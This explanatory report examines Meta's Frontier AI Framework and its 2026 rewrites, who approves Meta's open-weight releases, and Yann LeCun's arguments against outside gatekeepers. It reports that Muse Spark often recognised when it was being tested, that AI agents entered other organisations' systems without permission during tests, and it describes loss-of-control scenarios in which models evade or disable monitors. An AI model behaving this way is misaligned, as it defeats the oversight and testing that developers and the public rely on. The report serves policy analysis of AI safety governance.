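# Meta's Frontier AI Framework and How Meta Decides to Release Open-Weight Models

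## What do Meta's rules say about when a model is too dangerous to release?

Since February 2025, Meta has had written rules for deciding when one of its general-purpose AI models is too dangerous to release. Meta wrote the rules itself and rewrote them in April 2026. They were first called the Frontier AI Framework, then the Advanced AI Scaling Framework and, by October 2026, the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. They cover only catastrophes, such as an attack with a biological weapon or a very large cyberattack. Meta handles other harms under separate policies.

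### Open weights and the Seoul commitments

These rules attract interest largely because Meta regularly publishes its models' weights, the numbers a model acquires in training, for anyone to download. Meta planned in August 2026 to do this with its Muse Spark 1.2 model, according to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026). Anyone who downloads the weights has a copy of the model. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can filter requests, watch for abuse, close accounts, and repair or withdraw the model if it later discovers a danger. It can do none of this to a copy on someone else's machine, so Meta cannot take back a release if it misjudges the model. The owner of a copy can also retrain it, which can remove its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Large models no longer need a data centre, either. The one Meta opened in October 2026 has 816 billion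 parameters and runs on two Apple desktop computers, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).

Starting in 2023, Meta published the weights of successive versions of its Llama language models, while OpenAI and Anthropic kept their leading models closed. In April 2026, the first Muse Spark became Meta's first model without open weights, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. Meta resumed publishing weights later that year.

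Meta's rules grew out of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary pledges that Meta and other developers signed in May 2024 at an international AI summit in Seoul. Each company agreed to set and publish its own thresholds, meaning the levels of risk it would consider intolerable unless it could reduce them. Meta published its thresholds in the Frontier AI Framework on 3 February 2025.

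### The 2025 framework, step by step

In the Frontier AI Framework, Meta (2025) started with the disasters it wanted to prevent and worked back to the model. Some other developers had set their thresholds by capability, counting a model as dangerous once it could do a certain thing. Meta reasoned that capabilities change quickly, while the outcomes worth preventing stay much the same. It also wanted to avoid treating a model as dangerous merely because it had a skill that could be used for either good or harm.

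Meta starts with a catastrophic outcome and works back to the model capabilities that could enable it. One outcome on its list is the spread of known biological or chemical weapons of medium impact to people of low or moderate skill. Meta then describes a threat scenario, or how a model could help cause that outcome. In this case, a small cell of such people gains enough scientific and practical ability to succeed at complex chemical and biological work. Finally, Meta lists the enabling capabilities the model would need for the scenario to happen: graduate-level knowledge of biology and chemistry, doctoral-level proficiency in the relevant specialty, and the ability to summarise technical material for a lay reader. Meta published these only as examples, and withheld the detailed steps of each scenario while it worked out how to balance transparency against security.

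The 2025 list had three outcomes in each of two risk domains. The cybersecurity outcomes were a fully automated break-in to a company network with the best current defences; automated discovery and use of unknown flaws in popular software before defenders could patch them; and fraud large enough to do widespread economic damage. The chemical and biological outcomes were the one just described, the spread of high-impact biological weapons to skilled groups, and the development of new biological agents by groups with extensive resources.

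Meta put an outcome on the list only if it met four criteria. It had to be plausible, meaning that Meta could trace a causal path to it and simulate at least one scenario along that path. It had to be catastrophic, with large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible effects. It had to be "net new", meaning that nobody could already cause it at that scale, at that cost or with that level of skill using existing tools. And it had to be instantaneous or irremediable, so that people would feel the effects at once or have no feasible way to prevent them. These criteria produce a short list that a company can test against, but they exclude catastrophes that unfold gradually, which Meta acknowledged in the 2026 version and left to its other safety processes.

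Meta first tests an early version of the model for the enabling capabilities, in what it calls an "absence validation test". If the model does badly, it cannot carry out the scenario, and training continues. If it does well enough, Meta tests whether the model could enable the scenario itself. The 2025 document contains no fixed pass mark for either step. Meta said the science of evaluation was not yet advanced enough for one, so experts would deliberate and senior managers would approve the final assessment.

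The result puts the model at one of three risk levels. A model is critical-risk if it would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario and Meta cannot mitigate that risk in the planned release. Meta said it would stop developing such a model. A model is high-risk if it gives significant uplift towards a scenario but does not enable the whole scenario. Significant uplift means that people do significantly better at the dangerous task with the model than with the resources they already have. Meta would not release a high-risk model. A moderate-risk model gives no significant uplift, and Meta could release it.

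Meta's rule to "stop development" of a critical-risk model allowed work to resume later. Meta regarded each threat scenario as one essential part of a longer path to disaster, so even if a model could carry out the scenario, other obstacles might still prevent the disaster. The company would therefore pause development, try to reduce the risk to moderate, and look for those obstacles. If it found any, it would add them to the framework as new threat scenarios and retest the model, which could then drop from critical to high risk. If it found none, development would stay paused until adequate safeguards existed. A high-risk model's rating could also fall, since Meta's listed measure was to add safeguards until the risk was moderate.

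### What "uniquely enable" leaves out

Whether a model reached the critical level depended almost entirely on whether it was uniquely enabling. Meta defined such a model as "an essential controlling factor" in an outcome, and added that the threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Applying this definition means judging what would happen without the model, which depends on what else is available.

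Suppose that novices using textbooks, the internet and older AI models complete 30% of a dangerous laboratory workflow, and novices who also have Meta's new model complete 50%. The uplift is 20 percentage points, which Meta might well call significant. Now suppose that a rival publishes an equally good model before Meta releases its own. Novices without Meta's model can use the rival's, so they also complete 50%. The measured uplift falls to zero, even though Meta's model would still help a novice exactly as much as before.

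Meta's 2025 framework judges a model against what is already available. It defines an uplift study as an experiment with a control group that has only existing resources, "such as textbooks, the internet, and existing AI models". The critical level applies only to a model that uniquely enables a threat scenario. A model would not meet that test if an equally capable one were available, because the scenario could still occur without it.

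There is a reasonable case for measuring risk this way. If an attacker can get the same help from another company's model, withholding Meta's model prevents no attack and deprives everyone of its benefits. But this argument holds only if the help is truly the same. A rival that hosts its model can later add filters or withdraw it, whereas copies of an open Meta model stay in circulation. Meta's definition of the control group doesn't distinguish between hosted and open models. An experimenter could account for the difference by giving the control group the rival's model with its safeguards switched on, but the definition doesn't require this.

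Small increases in risk can also add up. Suppose five developers release models in turn, and each model lifts the novices by four percentage points. Each developer compares its model with what is already public and could reasonably judge the uplift insignificant, but together the five releases take the novices from 30% to 50%.

Meta's 2025 reasoning also contained a slip here. The company wrote that a model that does not uniquely enable a scenario cannot be used to bring about the catastrophe, because that part of the path "is still a barrier". This is true if the model is too weak to enable the scenario, but not if it fails to be unique only because another model can do the job equally well, since the barrier is then already gone.

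### The April 2026 rewrite

The second version, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, is dated 7 April 2026 and ends with a change log. Meta replaced "uniquely enable" with "substantially contribute to" as the main standard, changed the consequences at each level, and added a third risk domain. Meta called the new version "more rigorous" a day later in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026).

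| Level | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | The model would uniquely enable a threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. **Stop development.** | Continued development could substantially contribute to a threat scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. **Develop with mitigations.** |
| High | The model gives significant uplift towards a threat scenario but does not enable one. **Do not release.** | Deployment could substantially contribute to a threat scenario. **Deploy with mitigations.** |
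| Moderate ("moderate or lower" in 2026) | The model gives no significant uplift. **Release.** | The model could not substantially contribute to any threat scenario. **Deploy.** |

The trigger is now easier to reach. A model contributes substantially if it is "a material factor" in the outcome, and several models can be material factors at once. The wording also changed from what a model "would" do to what it "could" do. One half of the critical level still uses the older standard, though Meta kept only the phrase about an essential controlling factor and dropped the sentence about a scenario that would not occur "without this particular model". Meta also removed the procedure for moving a critical model down a level after finding further obstacles on the path to disaster. The 2026 scenarios are meant to represent the whole path.

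The consequences, by contrast, have become less strict, at least in their wording, but the rules have changed less than their labels, which went from stopping to going ahead. The 2025 rules already let a model proceed once safeguards had brought its risk down to moderate. The 2026 rules set the same condition for deployment at both of the upper levels, and add that Meta must have "defined, implemented and validated" the safeguards. In July 2026, Meta released a model that it had rated high before safeguards and moderate or lower after them, according to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026). The 2025 wording would not clearly have forbidden the same decision.

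However, the 2026 version does loosen some rules. In 2025 Meta committed to pausing development of a model that appeared critical while it investigated. The 2026 table allows development to continue if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels". That phrase leaves a lot of room for judgment, though elsewhere in the document Meta ties continued development to safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. The rules on access are also vaguer. The 2025 version limited access to a critical model to "a small number of experts" and access to a high-risk model to a core research team. The 2026 version replaces both limits with "protocols for heightened access controls".

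Meta's table uses the word "mitigations" for both hosted and open-weight releases, but the measures available differ. For a hosted model, they can include filters, identity checks and monitoring, all of which Meta can tighten after release. Most of these don't carry over to an open-weight model, whose safeguards have to be in the weights themselves and withstand users who may try to train them away. For open releases, Meta undertakes to consider adversaries who can retrain the model, and to give the model extra training in the dangerous subject to estimate the most it could do. If Meta holds to that, a high-risk model should be much harder to clear for open release than for release on Meta's own servers.

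### Loss of control

The new risk domain, loss of control, covers situations in which people lose the ability to direct, modify, contain or shut down AI systems that can significantly affect the world, and cannot feasibly regain that ability. Meta considered many of the disasters that might follow hard to foresee, so instead of trying to list them, it defined the domain's outcomes as the failure of two things that keep such systems in check.

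One outcome is that developers can no longer judge a model's safety before they deploy it. This might happen because AI research speeds up until new behaviour appears faster than anyone can test for it, or because models behave differently in tests than in use. The other outcome is that people can no longer monitor a model while it operates, because it disables the monitors or learns to evade them. Meta treats sabotage and evasion as separate scenarios, since they require different skills and call for different defences.

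This addition helps explain why developing a model can be enough to reach the new critical level, even if Meta never releases it. Withholding a model gives some protection against terrorists, who need access to use it. But a model could evade its monitors inside Meta, before a rule about release could prevent it. Meta accepts that loss of control may be about as likely with internal use as with any other kind.

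Meta also named two areas that it considers too immature for thresholds: radiological and nuclear weapons, and AI that operates physical systems such as drones or power grids. For radiological and nuclear weapons, it believes that a shortage of materials holds attackers back more than a shortage of expertise. Meta also changed several outcomes in the older domains, making them broader in some ways and narrower in others. In the first cyber scenario, the network now needs only the defences typical of its kind, whereas the 2025 version required the best available. But the attack must now cause large-scale casualties or significant financial loss, which the 2025 version did not require. The weapons that skilled groups might obtain now include high-impact chemical weapons as well as biological ones.

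### Two baselines in one document

The invented example with the two rival models comes out differently under the new rules, though it is hard to tell how differently. Meta rewrote the "net new" criterion so that an outcome now qualifies if nobody could bring it about with existing tools "without access to general-purpose AI". Under the 2025 wording, a public model that made an attack possible could have taken that attack off the list of risks, because existing tools would then be enough, but the 2026 wording keeps it on. Meta changed the cyber scenarios in a similar way. In 2025 it compared the cost of an AI-assisted attack mainly with black-market prices, and it now compares cost and time with what would be feasible without frontier AI.

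Meta did not change its definition of an uplift study, in which the control group still has "existing AI models". So Meta decides which dangers to count by comparison with a world without general-purpose AI, but may then measure a particular model's contribution against a world where such AI is widespread. In the example, the dangerous workflow remains in scope because novices managed less without the new models, but an uplift study run after the rival's release would still show zero uplift. Meta's model is very likely "a material factor" when compared with a world without such models, but not when compared with the control group. Meta's definition of "substantially contribute" does not specify which comparison applies.

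The practical effect may be smaller than this suggests, because uplift studies are only one of Meta's methods. Meta also compares models with human experts, a baseline that doesn't change when a rival releases a model. Still, a study with human subjects is the most direct evidence of what a model adds, so it is awkward that its baseline rises with every release.

### Which models count as frontier AI

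These thresholds apply only to models that Meta classifies as frontier AI, and the 2025 framework contained two versions of that test. The passage on scope covered models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced models, while the appendix of definitions included only models that "exceed" them. The difference matters for a company that is catching up, because a model that only equaled the best on the market would be covered under the first wording but not the second. When Meta revised the definition in 2026, its change log quoted only the "exceed" wording as the text being replaced.

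On that narrower reading, a developer that never took the lead could keep publishing powerful open-weight models without ever having to apply its own thresholds. This was a realistic possibility for Meta. The Decoder described Muse Spark, which was released more than a year after the framework, as the company's first frontier model. The publication was using "frontier" in its ordinary sense, not Meta's, but a company in that position would want to know which of the two definitions applied.

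The 2026 test is broader, and a model can meet it in either of two ways:

- The model's capabilities in a catastrophic risk domain are enough. It qualifies if it is reasonably likely to be more capable there than Meta's existing models or than the most advanced models. It also qualifies if it is likely to be at least as advanced as a model that Meta has already found could substantially contribute to a threat scenario without safeguards.
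- Meta used at least 10^26 arithmetic operations to train it, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. That is a hundred trillion trillion operations.

This closes most of the gap. The rules now apply to a new model that beats Meta's previous best in a field such as biology, even if a competitor's model is better. They also apply to a model that only equals an earlier one Meta judged dangerous. Very large models are covered by the count of operations, whatever Meta expects of them. For smaller models, much still depends on Meta's forecast of what is "reasonably likely", which it must make before it has the full test results.

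The rules still had their April name in the Muse Spark 1.1 report of 9 July 2026. By 15 October, when Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open, it had renamed them the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. Meta announced that the model "met the thresholds our framework requires for release", but the announcement does not list those thresholds. No copy of the renamed framework was found for this report, so it is unknown whether anything besides the name changed. Under the April rules, Meta had committed to publish a justification for any modification and to record it in the change log.

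## Who approves a release, and does anyone outside Meta have a say?

Under the April 2026 rules, two Meta executives decide whether a model is safe enough to release. Outside experts can advise them and test the model, but neither the 2025 nor the 2026 version of the framework lets anyone outside the company block a release. In August 2026, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, promised to give the board of directors a role in these decisions.

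### How Meta reaches a decision

The process begins before Meta has a finished model. Staff set out what they expect the model to be able to do, what people will use it for, how much computing power it will need and how Meta plans to deploy it, with options ranging from internal use to open release. They then choose a "reference class" of comparable models from Meta and other developers to help them track the new model's progress and anticipate its risks. Meta also holds periodic workshops to look for catastrophic outcomes and threat scenarios missing from its list, and designs new tests for any it finds.

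Meta does not run the same tests on every model. Good results in one area lead to further tests, so a model that codes well would normally be tested for its use in cyberattacks. Testers typically use a version without safeguards to find the most harm the model could do. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk use the results to rate the model's risk as critical, high, or moderate or lower. Engineers then add safeguards and check that they are adequate.

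Before deployment, staff assess the residual risk, the risk that remains with safeguards in place. They usually revisit the threat scenarios, using the test results and any reported incidents with similar models. The research or product teams review this assessment, joined by people from other disciplines "as needed". The executives can then ask for more testing, require more safeguards or approve the model.

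Meta's text is inconsistent about who makes the final decision. In one passage, the decision belongs to the Chief AI Officer "or" the Director of Alignment and Risk, while in another, deployment requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. The director works under the Chief AI Officer, who could presumably overrule the director. This is still clearer than the 2025 framework, which left approval to a "leadership team" without naming its members or their posts.

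Alexandr Wang is the Chief AI Officer. Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, called the Muse Spark launch a bellwether for Zuckerberg's multibillion-dollar investment in AI. Wang therefore has a strong reason to want models released, as well as the duty to hold back dangerous ones.

Meta has some internal checks on these two executives. A separate governance team periodically reviews how Meta manages risk, and the board oversees compliance. Meta is also developing a procedure for employees to report breaches of the rules, anonymously if they wish, with protection against retaliation. But every report would go to the governance team, the director and the Chief AI Officer, so Wang would receive even complaints that he had misjudged a model.

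### Where outsiders come in

Outside experts can join the workshops on new threats, help design the tests that follow, contribute to the risk assessment, and take part in red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find out how it fails. Meta qualifies each of these roles with a phrase such as "where relevant" or "when appropriate", and Meta decides when they apply. In a footnote, Meta does accept that work on certain catastrophic risks will "necessarily" involve government officials, because only they have the knowledge to assess those risks. This gives officials a part in studying the threat but no vote on the release.

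The public can examine a model's weights only after Meta has published them. Meta counts this scrutiny among the benefits of openness, and it is one, since outside researchers may well find problems that Meta missed. Their findings can improve the next model or help companies that run the current one add protections, but Meta cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) indicates how much influence outside testers have. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, found that Muse Spark recognised when it was being tested more often than any model Apollo had examined before. A model that knows it is being tested may behave better than it does in use. Meta investigated and found that this awareness had affected the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them about dangerous capabilities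 or the launch decision. A separate outside team found a handful of ways around the model's safeguards, and Meta fixed most of them before launch. Outsiders therefore changed both the product and what the public learned about it, but Meta's executives decided whether the findings were serious enough to delay the release.

### The board pledge

On 10 August 2026, Zuckerberg announced in Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone* that the company was changing its governance so that "our independent board of directors" could approve the safety criteria for releases. The directors would also review whether each release meets them. He wrote that it was in nobody's interest for him or anyone else to be "a sole decision-maker" on the deployment of superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human ability.

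This wording gives the directors more power over the criteria than over any particular model. If Meta needs their approval for the criteria, they can withhold it. But a review can stop a release only if it happens beforehand and its result is binding, and Zuckerberg promised neither. The timing matters most for open weights, because a review after release could identify a mistake but not undo it.

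Calling a board "independent" also usually means only that most of its members are not company managers and have no major business ties to the company. Such directors are still part of Meta's governance, and their job is to look after the company's interests. Zuckerberg has long chaired the board, and he did not say which directors would do the new work or whether he would take part.

Zuckerberg also has the votes to choose the directors. He owns 13% of Meta but controls 61% of its votes, according to a Fortune headline. A director who blocked a model he wanted to release would therefore depend on him for re-election. He acknowledged that Meta is "a founder-controlled company", but pointed out that the heads of all the leading AI companies have extensive authority over releases. He encouraged the others to set up something similar and thought an industry-wide version would help.

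Even if Meta carries out the pledge in full, it would not amount to outside sign-off, where a developer cannot release a model without an independent body's approval. The pledge could still be useful, because directors who do not build models have less personal stake in a launch than Wang does and could demand evidence that he might otherwise accept on trust. It is unclear whether they have done so yet. Meta did not mention the board when it announced its largest open release two months later.

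Zuckerberg separately proposed that AI companies give the US government unfinished versions of their new models, so that it could find and repair weaknesses in critical systems before release. Meta included "review" among the purposes of this early access, but Zuckerberg wanted to keep any delay to a minimum and did not propose that officials should approve releases.

### Releases from Llama 4 to Muse Glimmer

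The first big release after Meta published its rules was Llama 4, in April 2025, with open weights. In the model card, which describes the models and was published with them, Meta covered tests for chemical, biological and cyber risks and concluded that the models did not plausibly enable catastrophic cyber outcomes. But the card did not place Llama 4 at any of the framework's three levels, so readers could not tell how Meta had applied the framework, or whether it considered the models to be frontier AI at all. When Meta rewrote the rules a year later, it committed to publishing preparedness reports, which include a model's risk assessment, its test results and the reasons for deploying it.

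In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". The Decoder inferred that Meta would probably not release its most advanced models openly. That proved correct for Muse Spark, which Meta launched on 8 April 2026 without releasing its weights. The table shows what Meta published about the risks of its main releases under the rules.

| Model | Release | Weights | Published assessment |
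|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | Open | Model card, with no framework risk level |
| Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | Closed | Full report dated 20 days later |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 9 July 2026 | Closed | Full report dated the same day |
| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | Open | Model card, with a framework risk level |
| Muse Spark Open | 15 October 2026 | Open | Model card, with a full report promised "soon" |

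The Muse Spark report is the best evidence of how Meta applies its thresholds. Meta rated the model without safeguards as high risk for chemical and biological threats, because it could not rule out a substantial contribution to a threat scenario. It rated the cyber and loss-of-control risks moderate or lower. Meta rated the chemical and biological risk moderate or lower once safeguards were in place, and released the model inside its Meta AI assistant.

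The rules don't settle whether Meta should compare a model with a world that already has similar ones, but some of its test results bear on the question. Meta tested Muse Spark on the hardest steps in obtaining, making and using chemical and biological weapons. Muse Spark scored 66.7 on the chemical tests, against 53.3 for the best of three unnamed open-weight models. On the biological tests, that same open-weight model scored 56.3 and Muse Spark scored 50.0. Although a model close to Muse Spark's ability was therefore already free to download, Meta did not lower its rating for that reason in this case. It rated Muse Spark high and stressed that the model had done substantially better than human experts on knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting.

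However, the favourable rating after safeguards applied only to a model running on Meta's own servers. Meta AI refused 98.0% of the dangerous requests in one biology test and 99.4% in a chemistry test, but these rates are for the whole deployed system, which includes protections outside the model. Meta also relied on monitoring to spot people who kept trying. It did not test what would happen if someone retrained Muse Spark for a harmful purpose, because it assumed users would not have access to the weights. It also did not fully assess the risk of new biological weapons, which it considered less relevant to a model available only through its own products. Releasing the weights would have required new evidence on both points.

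Meta followed with two more closed releases. Muse Spark Contemplating, a version that sets several AI agents to work on one problem, kept the same risk levels as the original, according to Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026). For Muse Spark 1.1, released in July, Meta also rated cybersecurity risk as high before safeguards.

Meta returned to open weights in August with Muse Glimmer, a much smaller model with 30 billion parameters. It announced Glimmer alongside Zuckerberg's essay and promised to open the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2 "in coming weeks", according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). Glimmer's model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B*, covers all three of the framework's risk domains and puts the chemical and biological risk at moderate or lower. A model of this size may not count as frontier AI under Meta's rules, in which case the rules didn't require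 a preparedness report.

### Muse Spark Open

Muse Spark Open is a much harder test of the process. Meta released its weights on 15 October 2026, about nine weeks after promising them. The model uses 42 billion of its 816 billion parameters at a time. The title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies it as Muse Spark 1.2, and *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) reaches the same conclusion. Meta already had newer models by the time of the release. Lambert also estimates that the extra safety training lowered the model's score by about one point on a widely used index of model ability.

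That training was Meta's main concession to the risks of open weights. On the model card, which Lambert quotes, Meta wrote that the training makes the model "more robust against misuse as a standalone model without system guardrails". Meta also recommended that anyone deploying the model add their own guardrails, but it can't make malicious users do so. The licence includes an acceptable use policy, but Lambert expects many users to ignore the licence and Meta to pursue only the worst violations.

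Meta announced that the model had met its thresholds but gave no risk level, either before or after safeguards. Before safeguards, Muse Spark 1.1 had been high risk in two domains, and version 1.2 probably was too if it was at least as capable. In that case, the April rules would have required Meta to reduce the risk to moderate or lower without the filters and monitoring it uses on its own servers.

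Meta could have justified a moderate rating by showing that the new safety training withstands attempts to remove it. That would be strong evidence because it would not depend on what other developers do. Meta could also have argued that the model adds little to what people can already download. Lambert places Muse Spark Open behind two earlier Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. This argument is weaker, and it would be a change from April, when Meta rated Muse Spark high even though a comparable open model existed. Meta did not say in its announcement which argument it used.

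A preparedness report should answer that question. In April, Meta promised to publish one for each frontier release, open or closed, "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment". It also promised to update a report promptly if a change in circumstances materially altered the risk, and gave a move from closed deployment to open release as an example. For Muse Spark Open, Meta referred readers to the model card for detailed results and said a full evaluation report would be "available soon".

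Meta never set a deadline, so a short delay would not clearly break its promise. Muse Spark also launched before its report was published, as The Decoder noted at the time. But the same delay matters more for an open model, because Meta can't withdraw the model if a reader of the report finds a serious error.

### Why Meta opened one model and kept the other

A few days before releasing Muse Spark Open, Meta launched a stronger model, Muse Wonder, and kept its weights closed. Wang said that Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons, but wants to keep offering good open alternatives. Kitson (2026) paraphrases Bloomberg's account of this explanation in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, so Wang may have been more specific.

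As reported, these reasons do not amount to a finding under the framework. "Security" could mean that Muse Wonder would be too dangerous with open weights, or only that Meta prefers to be cautious. "Performance" has no obvious connection with catastrophic risk, and may mean that Meta wants to keep its best model to itself. The framework allows this, because Meta may release a model that meets the thresholds but doesn't have to, and it reserves the right to consider other factors.

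Meta has also been free to keep its release plans private. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when Meta launched Muse Spark 1.3 in September, it would not say whether it would open the weights. So far, every Muse model that Meta has opened has been smaller or older than its best closed model. This practice gives Meta time to see how people use and misuse a model on its own servers before it publishes the weights. The practice may limit risk as much as the thresholds do, but none of the published rules requires it, so Meta could drop it without amending them.

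## Why have Yann LeCun and Meta opposed outside gatekeepers?

Yann LeCun, who has since left Meta, was for years the best-known person there arguing against outside control of AI models. He thinks people exaggerate the dangers, while Meta accepts that advanced AI carries catastrophic risks but argues that restricting or delaying it would leave people less safe.

### LeCun's role at Meta

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on neural networks. At Meta he founded the FAIR research laboratory and became chief AI scientist. His job was long-term research, and a separate product group built the Llama models from 2023. He has said he had little to do with building them, though he pressed Meta to open the weights of Llama 2. It isn't known whether he had any say in the Frontier AI Framework or in release decisions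 under it.

LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to pursue work that Meta had no room for, according to TechCentral.ie. That was before Meta rewrote the framework or released any Muse model. He now chairs AMI Labs, an open-source company that has raised €1 billion to build AI that learns from the physical world. He therefore has a commercial interest in open models, and in language models proving to be a dead end.

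LeCun's plans for openness also went further than Meta's. In a 2026 speech at the United Nations, transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026), he described a shared model that many countries would train together without handing over their data. He had tried to interest Meta's leadership in the idea, but it "didn't quite fly".

### Are language models capable of dangerous autonomy?

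Much of LeCun's confidence comes from his low opinion of today's language models. "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs," he said in an interview quoted by Fortune (2025). In the UN speech he described them as good at storing knowledge and repeating it. He made an exception for coding and mathematics, where a computer can check whether a new answer is right. He did not expect human-level AI within two or three years. In 2024 he compared urgent calls to control superhuman AI to calls in 1925 to regulate jet airliners.

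Bengio replies in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024) that nobody knows how soon such systems will arrive, while laws and treaties take years to prepare. A system can also do damage without matching humans at everything. By late 2026, AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, often finish software work that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. In July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Anthropic has reported four cases of its models entering other organisations' systems without permission during tests, and Meta has disclosed a testing incident of its own.

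LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that such incidents were "totally preventable". He said the agents had done what they were asked, and he blamed leaks in their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them. Better sandboxes probably would have prevented much of this, but three of the world's best-funded AI developers failed to build them, and an open-weight model runs in whatever sandbox is provided by whoever downloads it, if any.

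In January 2026 LeCun called agents built on language models "a recipe for disaster", according to Stellar Moments' *Yann LeCun* (2026). His prediction about human-level AI is still unresolved. The idea that language models are too limited to cause serious trouble on their own has held up less well, at least in computing, one of the two fields where he acknowledges that they are capable.

### Regulating applications: the fight over SB 1047

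LeCun wants the law to regulate uses of AI, such as diagnosing patients or driving cars, but not research and development. While still at Meta, he warned that regulating research could be counterproductive, according to The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*.

LeCun made this case most forcefully against SB 1047, a 2024 California bill. It would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 operations. Their developers would have had to write a safety protocol, hire an outside auditor every year and be able to shut down copies they controlled. The bill would also have prohibited them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the state's attorney general could have sued if a violation led to a disaster. LeCun argued that if developers were liable for what others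 did with their models, they would stop publishing them, which would hurt universities and start-ups most. Meta also opposed the bill, partly because of its effect on open releases.

Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, signed a letter calling the bill the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. Rules on applications do little to stop someone who downloads a model to build a weapon, since that person is already breaking the law. Only the developer can test the model before that person gets it. LeCun replied that the bill rested on an illusion of existential risk, and that most researchers considered such concerns premature at best.

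Under the bill, developers would still have made the first judgment about their own models, so it would not have created outside sign-off. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly because it took no account of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, an objection close to LeCun's. Newsom also warned that smaller models, which the bill did not cover, might prove just as dangerous.

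### Whose interests do the warnings serve?

LeCun calls people who warn that AI could wipe out humanity "doomers". He applies the label to both executives who sell AI models and academics who don't, but he accuses the two groups of different things. In October 2023 he accused the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind of lobbying for rules that would leave a few companies in control of AI. Hinton pointed out at the time that he had left Google to speak freely about the danger. LeCun replied that Hinton and Bengio were inadvertently helping companies that wanted to ban open models.

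LeCun has since become blunter. In May 2026 he said "Don't listen to CEOs," because they have a vested interest in making their products seem powerful (Capacity, *‘Don’t listen to CEOs’*, 2026). In November he accused Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of exaggerating AI's dangers since GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, so that governments would outlaw open models. Anthropic says it never sought a ban (Faisal, *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud*, 2026).

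LeCun was responding to a video of Amodei telling Congress in 2023 that nobody can monitor or take back a model once its weights are public. That is true whatever Amodei's motives. LeCun's account of those motives is a little strained, since he told Forlini that warning people AI might kill them was "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". Such warnings could win over lawmakers while frightening customers, but a company willing to frighten its customers may simply believe what it is saying. LeCun's concern about who benefits from regulation is sounder, because a large company can afford audits and legal staff more easily than a small one, whether or not anyone is sincere.

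### Do open models make people safer?

In the UN speech, LeCun predicted that AI assistants would soon supply most of what people read and learn. No assistant is free of bias, so he considered it dangerous for democracy and for smaller languages if a few American and Chinese companies controlled them all. He argued that people need a variety of assistants for the same reason they need a variety of newspapers. He compared limits on access to restricting the printing press in the 15th century and called them "medieval obscurantism".

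This is a good argument for having many capable open models, but a weaker one for opening every model, since a government can adapt a model to its own language without needing one that is good at designing pathogens. Hinton has compared publishing the weights of large models to selling nuclear weapons in an electronics shop. The cost of training keeps such models out of most criminals' hands, and publication removes that barrier. Bengio adds that attackers can prepare in secret and need only one weakness, while defenders have to protect everything.

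LeCun considers these dangers "very widely overstated" and expects defenders to have good AI of their own. He also points out that open-source software runs much of the internet and is more secure than proprietary software. But researchers can't read a model's weights to fix a flaw, as anyone can with open-source code, and an attacker who has a copy of the model has no reason to install a fix.

A report of 24 November 2026 from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, described in CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), contains evidence for both sides. The centre had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, as attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but they were not new kinds of attack, and good security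 practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

Criminals did use open models, as the critics predicted, though LeCun was right that ordinary defences would still work. But many organisations don't follow good practice, and more of them will be harmed as attacks become cheaper. The resold access also shows that criminals can still use models whose weights are closed. None of this settles the biological case, where defenders can't issue a patch.

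### Will engineers solve safety as they go?

LeCun expects AI to become safe the way jet engines did, through years of engineering. He has proposed a design called objective-driven AI. Before acting, the system predicts the results of different actions, then chooses the ones that best serve its goal without breaking built-in guardrails. Because the guardrails limit every plan, users should not be able to override them with prompts.

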